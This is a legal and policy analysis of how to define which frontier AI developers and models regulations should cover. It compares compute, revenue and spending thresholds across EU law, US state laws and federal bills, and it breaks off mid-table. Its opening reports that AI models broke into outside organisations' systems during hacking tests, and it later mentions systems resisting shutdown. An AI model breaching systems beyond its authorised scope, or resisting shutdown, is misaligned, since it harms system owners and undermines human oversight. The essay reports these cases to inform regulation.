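An unreleased model was involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test of OpenAI models' hacking abilities. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The three Anthropic models that entered outside systems during tests were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July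 2026).

A trigger based on release would not have covered the internal models at both companies. If one of Anthropic's other models was already on sale when it broke in, the company would have had duties for it, but only because the model also had customers. The people whose systems the models entered were harmed whether or not they were customers.

A threshold based on user numbers would also have missed a company's hacking tests on its own model. Röttger and colleagues would count employees who use a model on a company's private network, but even a large AI company has only thousands of staff, far below a threshold in the millions. Rules for particular uses, such as hiring, lending or policing, would not have covered the tests either. Laws against breaking into computers do cover the result, but they apply after the damage is done, and many require intent, which is difficult to prove if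 no person told the software to attack.

A compute threshold or a capability test could have identified the models in time, but that would have helped only if the resulting duties applied before release. Legislators have to choose both a measure that identifies a model and an event that triggers the duties, because identifying a model early does little good if the duties start late.

### Models kept in-house under EU law

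It is disputed whether the EU made that mistake. The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model "on the market" in the Union, which seems to exclude a model that a company keeps for itself. Andrš argues that companies cannot rely on this reading, and that the Act may bind them even if they never release the model. She adds that the question matters especially if companies use their models to build the next ones.

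Pistillo's memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research is the fullest legal analysis, though it was a preprint that had not yet been reviewed. His most persuasive argument that the Act covers internal use relies on the difference between a model and a system. The Act covers a company that puts a system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An AI company that wants its model to do useful work will normally build it into a system, such as a coding agent with permission to run programs. Under Recital 97, the model should count as placed on the market if its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. The duties for models would then apply even if the company had sold nothing.

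Suppose an American company gives its staff a coding agent based on an unreleased model, and engineers in its Dublin office start to use it. On Pistillo's reading, the company has put the agent into service in the Union, so the model is covered. The case is weaker if all the engineers work in California. But the Act also applies to a foreign system if people use its output in the Union, so the model might still be covered if the Californian staff send the agent's research results to colleagues in Dublin.

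Recital 97 exempts a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that books meeting rooms would qualify, but a company would find it harder to claim the exemption for a model that writes the code for its next commercial product.

Article 2(6) excludes models that a company developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads "sole" strictly, so a general model that also helps the legal department would remain covered. OpenAI's description of its model as an internal research model might help the company claim this exclusion, but it would not establish how its staff used the model.

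Article 2(8) is the most awkward provision for the July incidents because it excludes testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use is arguably outside the Act. If OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for everyday work, his argument would cover that model. If the hacking test came before any such use, the Act might not apply to the model that played the largest part in the break-in.

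The position is clearer for a model that a company intends to sell in the EU. The duty to assess risks covers its development, and Stan reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. The main uncertainty is about models that nobody outside the company will ever use. Pistillo's argument for covering them is plausible and fits the purpose of the rules, since it would be odd to exempt a company's most capable models because the company considers them too valuable or dangerous to sell. But the argument uses a recital to extend an article that mentions only the market, and a court could reject it.

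American legislators have addressed internal use more directly. Kwon and Casper compared the laws as of January 2026 and found that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both covered it explicitly. Developers had to send the authorities a summary every quarter and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have allowed enforcement only after a company released a system to outsiders.

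Explicitly covering internal use still leaves some problems unsolved. Both state laws imposed duties when a company used a model "extensively" internally, but neither defined the word. A company can also change an internal model every week, with no release date to prompt a new assessment. Under the EU's Code, the provider decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

The authorities would also have trouble noticing a violation. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can report what a public model does, but they cannot see one that runs only on its developer's computers. The state laws did not provide for independent checks of the companies' summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them,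 which safeguards are in place and who oversees them. Some of this could go into public documents and some into private reports to regulators, because a detailed account of a company's safeguards could help someone get around them.

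## Company size as the trigger

An AI company's internal models are hard to regulate one at a time, partly because the company can change them every week. A legislature could regulate the company instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that American statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses.

Their proposal is meant only for the five to ten American firms that, by their count, spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the most advanced systems. It leaves out software with a single task, such as processing insurance claims, and they accept that some rules about models and uses will still be necessary.

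### A threshold in dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general models counts, meaning those trained on large and varied data to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

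A company that spent $700 million last year and has budgeted $1.3 billion for this one would already be covered, because planned spending counts. The trigger therefore provides some of the early warning that makes training compute attractive, though it identifies a company to watch rather than a particular training run.

Proponents claim that the main advantage of a spending threshold is that it doesn't depend on how developers build their models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved through reinforcement learning and by doing more computation before each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that moves money from large training runs to methods like these may drop below a compute threshold, but its research budget stays the same.

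A spending threshold also avoids some arguments about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the work of generating artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. They also ask what happens if a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the compute threshold. States could answer differently, so the same model might be regulated in one state and not in another. All this work costs money, so a spending threshold counts it without assigning it to a particular model.

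Accountants would still disagree about which spending counts. A company may use the same chips for research and for customers' requests, and an engineer may divide her time between a general model and a narrow one. These problems are familiar from tax and financial reporting, which is an advantage, but a firm with a budget near a $1 billion threshold would have the same reason to count in its own favor as a developer near a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

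Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would rarely need to revise the trigger. This is plausible as long as advanced AI stays expensive to develop. If a laboratory could match the leaders for $200 million, a billion-dollar threshold would not cover it.

### Conduct that no single model explains

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures.

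Models can also be more dangerous in combination than individually. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a powerful autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own evaluation, but the agent could become dangerous if it had access to the weaker model. A similar problem arises if a company runs hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which comes near a compute threshold.

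Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a medicine, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by its developer. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, since a drugmaker's actions don't usually make a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. Many of the rules for banks apply to the whole institution and depend on its size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

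This approach would also change what companies report. If a law requires a report for each new model, someone must decide whether a fine-tuned or recombined model is new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or using, and report separately before any decision likely to increase the risk. The duty would not depend on a model's release, so it would cover internal models such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

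Capability triggers also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. A company that is already covered because of its budget doesn't escape any duties by skipping the test.

Choosing which companies to regulate doesn't determine how strict their duties should be. A law could cover every large developer and require only that each publish a document online. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants, and they admit they might disagree with each other about where in that range the rules should fall.

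### How American law added company size

The first American rules, in President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, applied regardless of the developer's size. They relied only on training compute, with a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one for biological models.

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, used the same 10^26 threshold in 2024. Critics objected that falling prices would bring a growing number of ordinary models above it, so legislators limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to do so. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

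*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom also commissioned, advised legislators to decide what a rule is for before choosing its threshold. It said that disclosure and outside assessments need not have the same threshold. It also recommended that the law allow for replacing a metric, not just changing the threshold's value. The report lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B among its examples of frontier models in March 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP only after training on about 520 trillion tokens, so a law with that threshold would almost certainly miss QwQ-32B.

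The California Legislature kept the 10^26 figure anyway in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, he was trying to move away from direct mandates and rely on disclosure. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties. Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that most of the act's duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

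New York made the same change in a few months. The RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, she and legislative leaders agreed to replace the cost condition with a threshold of $500 million in company revenue, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

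Using a company's revenue instead of a model's cost as the trigger changes which firms bear the heavier burden. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue spends $80 million training a model above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would not have covered it, but SB 53 imposes its full duties on the company. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that spends $150 million on such a model would have fallen under SB 1047, but has only the basic duties under SB 53.

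Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. It modelled much of its act on the other two, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes an important additional requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' safety framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

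| Measure | Model threshold | Company threshold | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | None | Safety plans; reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Vetoed September 2024 |
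| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: published safety framework, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
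| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on the California and New York laws | $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | As in California, plus annual independent audits of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

These laws are a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a similar compromise as a sensible intermediate step. In the version they described, a statute uses a model to identify a company and then regulates the company's conduct. But the state laws only partly regulate conduct at the company level. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework for its "frontier models", those above 10^26 operations. The framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased parameters, but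 the list of required topics doesn't mention stolen training methods. The framework also doesn't have to cover the developer's smaller models, even if they are dangerous in combination.

Requiring firms to meet both the revenue and compute thresholds places heavy duties on fewer harmless firms, but it also exempts any firm that falls below either one. A company with $20 billion in revenue that never trains a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under the New York act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover that company if it spent enough on general AI.

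A test based on the previous year's revenue also takes effect late. If a start-up earns $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it first counts as a large developer in January 2029, possibly after it has released several advanced models. A test based on planned spending would cover it sooner.

### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, is the most developed federal proposal with company tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers in general and defines two higher tiers, for which it counts the revenue and spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

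The bill defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a very large developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. Because the bill counts spending over three years, the lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The government would apply the test each month, so it could cover a fast-growing firm before the next calendar year.

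The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with each tier. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model it deploys and report serious incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers would have to retain a licensed outside organisation that could access their unredacted records at any time and would judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in these areas, and its sponsors give the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples.

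Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended using research spending as a trigger because it would reach the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revenue condition weakens that approach in one respect. A laboratory that spent $4 billion over three years on a very advanced model would stay in the lowest tier if its revenue were below $50 million, even though it had spent four times the amount required for the next tier.

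Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 avoids this problem by covering a developer of very large models if either its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators.

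This proposal would regulate Anthropic, so the company is helping to write its own rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that AI companies have expertise the government needs but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It adds that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation.

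The proposed scope places the burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so it is not obviously self-serving. The proposed limits on government power serve the company's interest more clearly. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had good reason to want these limits after the June export-control order, which Commerce imposed by letter. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary issue a temporary order, which the developer could then challenge.

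None of these bills has become law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought it could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that the old Congress has not passed when the new members take their seats in January lapses, and a sponsor must reintroduce it.

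Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It predicts that the new majorities will push for rules on frontier models, though a Republican president would have to sign them. The new House will include Wiener, who wrote the two California bills. Company size may not remain the trigger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, instead defines the systems it would prohibit by their abilities, such as accelerating AI research or continuing to operate when a human tries to shut them down.

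### A small firm with a dangerous model

Suppose a company of forty people with $30 million in annual revenue spends $120 million on a model that turns out to give real help to someone designing a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would not cover the company, since its spending is far below $1 billion, and Anthropic's trigger would not cover it either.

The state laws would cover it only if training took more than 10^26 operations, which is possible on this budget given Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for the chips. Even then, New York's law would require little. The company would have to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It would not have to summarise an assessment of catastrophic risk, because only large developers must do that. It would have to report a critical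 safety incident within 72 hours, but the act's main penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine the company for failing to report.

A model that works only with biological sequences would probably be exempt at any level of compute, because New York's definition requires a broad data set and a design for general use. The act also has no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

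Ball and Ramakrishnan take this problem more seriously than any other objection. They accept that rules for the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. If only a few smaller firms had such models, a separate set of company rules might work. If many did, governments could restrict the use and possession of powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

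Their other reply is that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first. This justifies having a company trigger, but not relying on it alone. They are open to an additional rule for any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, but they want legislators to write it cautiously while experts still disagree about how to recognise such an ability. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this need by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a small developer's model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk and its training had exceeded 10^26 operations.

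### A large firm with harmless models

A supermarket chain with $40 billion in revenue might spend $1.2 billion a year on software to forecast demand and plan deliveries. A rule based on revenue alone would treat it as a major AI developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition excludes it because forecasting software doesn't attempt a wide range of intellectual tasks. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude it unless the chain trains a general model above 10^26 operations.

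A harder case is a company that spends $1.2 billion on a general chatbot and ends up with a mediocre one. The spending trigger would cover this company, with no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure to exempt it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would answer that early regulation is largely a way to gather evidence. Nobody can be sure that a well-funded developer's models are harmless until somebody has examined them, and properties such as a tendency to deceive may appear during training. Including such a company would also cost it little if the duties are modest. If audits and reports cost $6 million a year, they would add half a percent to its AI budget.

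That reply is weaker for heavy duties such as permanent inspectors, which would be hard to justify at a company whose models had been unremarkable for years. A law could let such a company apply for lighter duties after several clean audits, so that company size would still trigger the rules but tested capability could be used to relax them.

### Revenue booked by a parent or abroad

California and New York both add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own when deciding whether it is large. They define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model and reports $20 million in revenue would therefore count as large if its parent company made $8 billion selling the laboratory's models. It would also count as large if the parent made the $8 billion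 from a business unrelated to AI, whereas Anthropic's test includes only revenue from AI.

The definition can leave out revenue that another company earns from a laboratory's model. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of an independent laboratory and sells access to its model. The cloud company books $900 million from these sales and pays the laboratory $300 million. If the minority stake doesn't amount to control, only the $300 million counts as the laboratory's revenue, and the laboratory avoids the heavier duties. New York's list of definitions does not include "control", so lawyers could dispute whether the stake qualifies.

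The FRONTIER Act may have a different gap. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary." Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns the laboratory directly. It looks like a drafting error, since the state laws include both direct and indirect control, but it is worth correcting before a company relies on it.

Companies could evade a spending trigger in similar ways. A group could buy $800 million of computing power through one subsidiary and pay $600 million in research salaries through another, so that neither reached $1 billion. Toner and Fist, summarising early workshops on how to define frontier AI, give a precedent from banking. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers split large payments into smaller ones to avoid this.

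Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking law has tests for common control, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and courts can sometimes look behind a company's separate legal identity. They add that so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier that any attempt to split one up would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for American companies, but their sample wording refers to a single "individual or entity" and omits affiliates, so a legislature that copied it would benefit from adding the states' definition.

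New York counts gross revenue wherever a company earned it, and the act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A foreign developer with $2 billion in revenue, all earned abroad, would therefore be a large frontier developer if it offered its model to customers in New York. But if it had no office or assets in the United States, a regulator would find it hard to verify its revenue or its research budget.

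## How lawyers see technical change

Whether a trigger is based on compute, test scores, user numbers or research budgets, legislators choose it once, and companies and courts then apply it for years to technology the legislators had never seen. Lawyers recognize several forms of the resulting problem.

Technical change can make a rule cover too much or too little. The EU presumption could catch too many models as computing gets cheaper, or miss dangerous ones as training methods improve. It can also become unclear how a rule applies. It is easy to decide what counts as "training" when one company trains a model once, but harder when a second company retrains it and a third merges it with another model. A rule becomes obsolete when the thing it measures stops mattering. Finally, a new technology can fall outside existing law. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Commission's draft of the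 AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

American export controls on supercomputers suffered from two of these problems in turn. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Later the metric stopped being useful, which raising the threshold could not fix. For several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation.

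### Technology neutrality

European lawmakers have tried since the late 1990s to avoid these problems through technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate effects or functions rather than a particular technology. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, distinguish three versions of it. The first is that the law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job. The second is that legislators should word a law so that it doesn't need constant amendment as technology changes. The third and most ambitious is that the law shouldn't steer innovation at all, and should leave customers to decide which technology succeeds.

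They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though the authors say the views are their own.

Telecommunications law shows how much the wording of a definition matters. A 2002 directive defined a communications network, roughly, as any system that conveys signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. That definition also covered kinds of network developed later. The directive's definition of a communications *service* worked less well because it covered only services that mainly conveyed signals. Services such as Skype offered calls between computers that did the same job as telephone calls but travelled over somebody else's network, so these services largely avoided the duties of telephone companies. The telephone companies complained for years until the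 EU rewrote the definition.

The AI Act follows the neutral approach when it defines an AI system by what it does, such as inferring from its input how to produce predictions or decisions, rather than by how developers build it. The 10^25 presumption breaks with this approach because it depends on how much computation a developer used in training. Suppose two models get the same results on every test, but one took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train and the other, which learned from a larger model's outputs, took 4 × 10^24. Only the first developer has to notify the Commission and argue for an exception.

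Meyers and colleagues add the practical objection that once a law contains a proxy, companies and officials spend their time on whether a model meets it instead of whether the model is dangerous. They prefer the number of users as a simple threshold because it is neutral between technologies and, they think, easier to measure and harder to game. The Joint Research Centre's study of reach gives reason to doubt that users are easy to count, since only the companies hosting a model can count them and no common reporting system exists.

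Neutrality is not absolute, and Meyers and colleagues accept that a technical criterion can be justified if it is a reasonable proxy for risk. They also argue that the compute presumption should matter less over time. It let the AI Office start work without a long argument over what "high-impact capabilities" means, but few companies build such models, so the office should eventually be able to examine each model on its merits. They contrast this with EU merger control, where simple turnover thresholds stay useful because officials would otherwise have to look at deals across the whole economy. The comparison is good for models already on the market but less convincing before training, when officials have no finished model to examine.

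During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued against the systemic-risk tier on grounds of neutrality, insisting that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology. If they had won, the Act might have become outdated sooner. Its original design sorted products by intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A provision aimed at one kind of technology therefore extended the law to products that the neutral provisions would have handled badly. Neutral wording also has a political drawback, because somebody has to define the general terms later, and under the AI Act much of that work falls to officials and private standards bodies rather than elected legislators.

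### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed a standard. With a rule, drivers usually know in advance what is legal, but 50 is too fast on an icy road. A standard can allow for the ice, but a driver may not learn what speed it required until a judge decides.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies this choice to AI. A definition can be a rule, which sets specific, objective criteria, or a standard, which describes a frontier model in general terms and leaves the details to whoever interprets it. Biden's executive order used both. Its standard described a "dual-use foundation model" as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. Pending more detailed criteria from the Commerce Department, its reporting duties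 used a rule of 10^26 operations. Article 51 of the AI Act also uses both. Its standard is high-impact capabilities, and its rule is that a model is presumed to have them above 10^25 operations.

The way a law joins its criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. In May 2024 California's SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The final bill replaced the comparison with the $100 million cost condition, joined by *and*. Consider three models from, say, 2029:

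| Invented model | Training compute | Cost | Performs like a 2024 model trained with 10^26? | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient model | 2 × 10^25 | $5 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Cheap large model | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Expensive large model | 3 × 10^27 | $400 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |

The legislators' version with "or" guarded against missing capable models as methods improved, but not against burdening small developers as prices fell. Their version with "and" guarded only against the second risk.

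A definition could instead depend on what regulators know. American law already does this for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and a company needs permission to manufacture anything that isn't on it. A similar AI law would cover a model only until regulators understood its abilities. This fits the word "frontier" better than a fixed number does. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a regulator would still need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or a procedure for deciding which models are familiar. The comparison with chemicals is also imperfect, because a developer can retrain a model every month while a chemical's formula stays the same.

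### Who may change the definition

A legislature can write the definition into a statute, leave it to an agency, or set a broad definition and let an agency add the details. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can act sooner, but collecting and answering comments on a proposed rule can still take an American agency several months to several years. White House review of major regulations typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China without the usual 30-day wait.

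The courts may then reject the change. Until 2024, the doctrine of *Chevron* deference required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

A dispute over electric motors illustrates the difference. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

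"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small electric motor". In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan warned that judges would decide "[w]hat rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that this is somewhat overstated, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. The danger arises when Congress only implies that power. If a federal law had copied SB 1047's May 2024 text without specifying who would calculate each year's equivalent of 10^26 operations, a developer could have challenged any figure an agency published.

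A broad grant of power brings a different risk, which is that a court may read it narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical law that lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" for licensing frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test after somebody invents a kind of AI that needs little compute. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had never clearly authorised a licensing scheme based on such a different and less objective criterion.

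The Constitution also bars Congress from handing over its legislative power, but this nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle for now. A statute need only give the agency an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In June 2025 it upheld a telecommunications subsidy under the existing test, although some justices want a stricter one.

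Maldonado's proposal to let a Commerce Department office define frontier AI by capability would need careful wording. The safest statute would name the term the office is to define, list the harms that matter, and expressly allow the office to replace compute with another measure.

The European Commission has clearer authority, since Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, which can change specified parts of an EU law without a full new law. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can't alter a law's essential elements. The Commission could plainly raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, but it probably couldn't abandon capability altogether and classify models only by their number of users.

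### Systemic risk as a legal category

Some critics object less to the compute threshold than to the legal category it places models in, "systemic risk". The journal article *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty about general-purpose models a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. Financial regulators also use the term "systemic risk", for the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others, and they can study past crises such as that of 2008. The AI Act applies the term to harms ranging from accidents to the erosion of democracy, most of which have no comparable record.

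Carey finds the test for entering the category circular because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard identifies the leading models but doesn't specify what makes them dangerous. The compute threshold is also based on observations of past models, so any correction will come after the technology has changed. He calls the result an empty formula, a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because it gives the impression of action but postpones the real decision.

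Carey compares this with an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was meant to let small fish escape so that stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned the idea, because catching the largest fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. The rule had turned one stage of a scientific debate into law, and he expects the same to happen with AI.

Carey objects that much of the work of filling the empty category falls to the companies that create the risk. Providers took part in drafting the Code of Practice, and they carry out their own risk assessments. Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure. As evidence, he cites the Code's third draft, which put risks to fundamental rights on a list for possible consideration rather than among those every provider had to assess.

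Carey also objects to the Act's separation of models from systems. A model can cause harm only once somebody builds it into a system. Yet a company that builds a popular chatbot on another firm's systemic-risk model may have little more than transparency duties, unless people use the chatbot for one of the Act's high-risk purposes. Carey acknowledges that extending the heavier duties to such companies could overwhelm small firms.

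The obvious reply is that the Act's drafters expected to make mistakes and so made it adaptable. The Commission can change the threshold, designate a model that falls below it, and revise its guidelines, and the Act requires regular reviews. Carey answers that companies can then predict only the procedure for changing the law, not what the changed law will require.

He is more convincing about the duties than about the threshold. His claim that the threshold gives no certainty in advance goes too far, because a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows before it starts that it must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so the Act does not assume that they are safe. But after notification the developer must reduce "systemic risks" that the Act describes only broadly, and the Act sets no numerical standard for when it has done enough.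 This uncertainty existed before the Act, and legislators had to choose who would resolve it. To write a more precise law, they would have had to list the dangers of a technology that had surprised them halfway through their work.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most companies find it harder to tell whether the duties apply to them at all. Few firms train a large model from scratch, but many fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on their own data. If every fine-tuner counted as the provider of a new model, a hospital that taught a chatbot its medical vocabulary would have the same legal status as OpenAI. But a company could rebuild a model almost completely and leave the duties with the original developer if no fine-tuner counted as a provider.

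Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The criterion is indicative, so the Commission can depart from it in an unusual case.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. Three invented companies fine-tune all of its parameters:

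| Company | Extra training text | Extra compute | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
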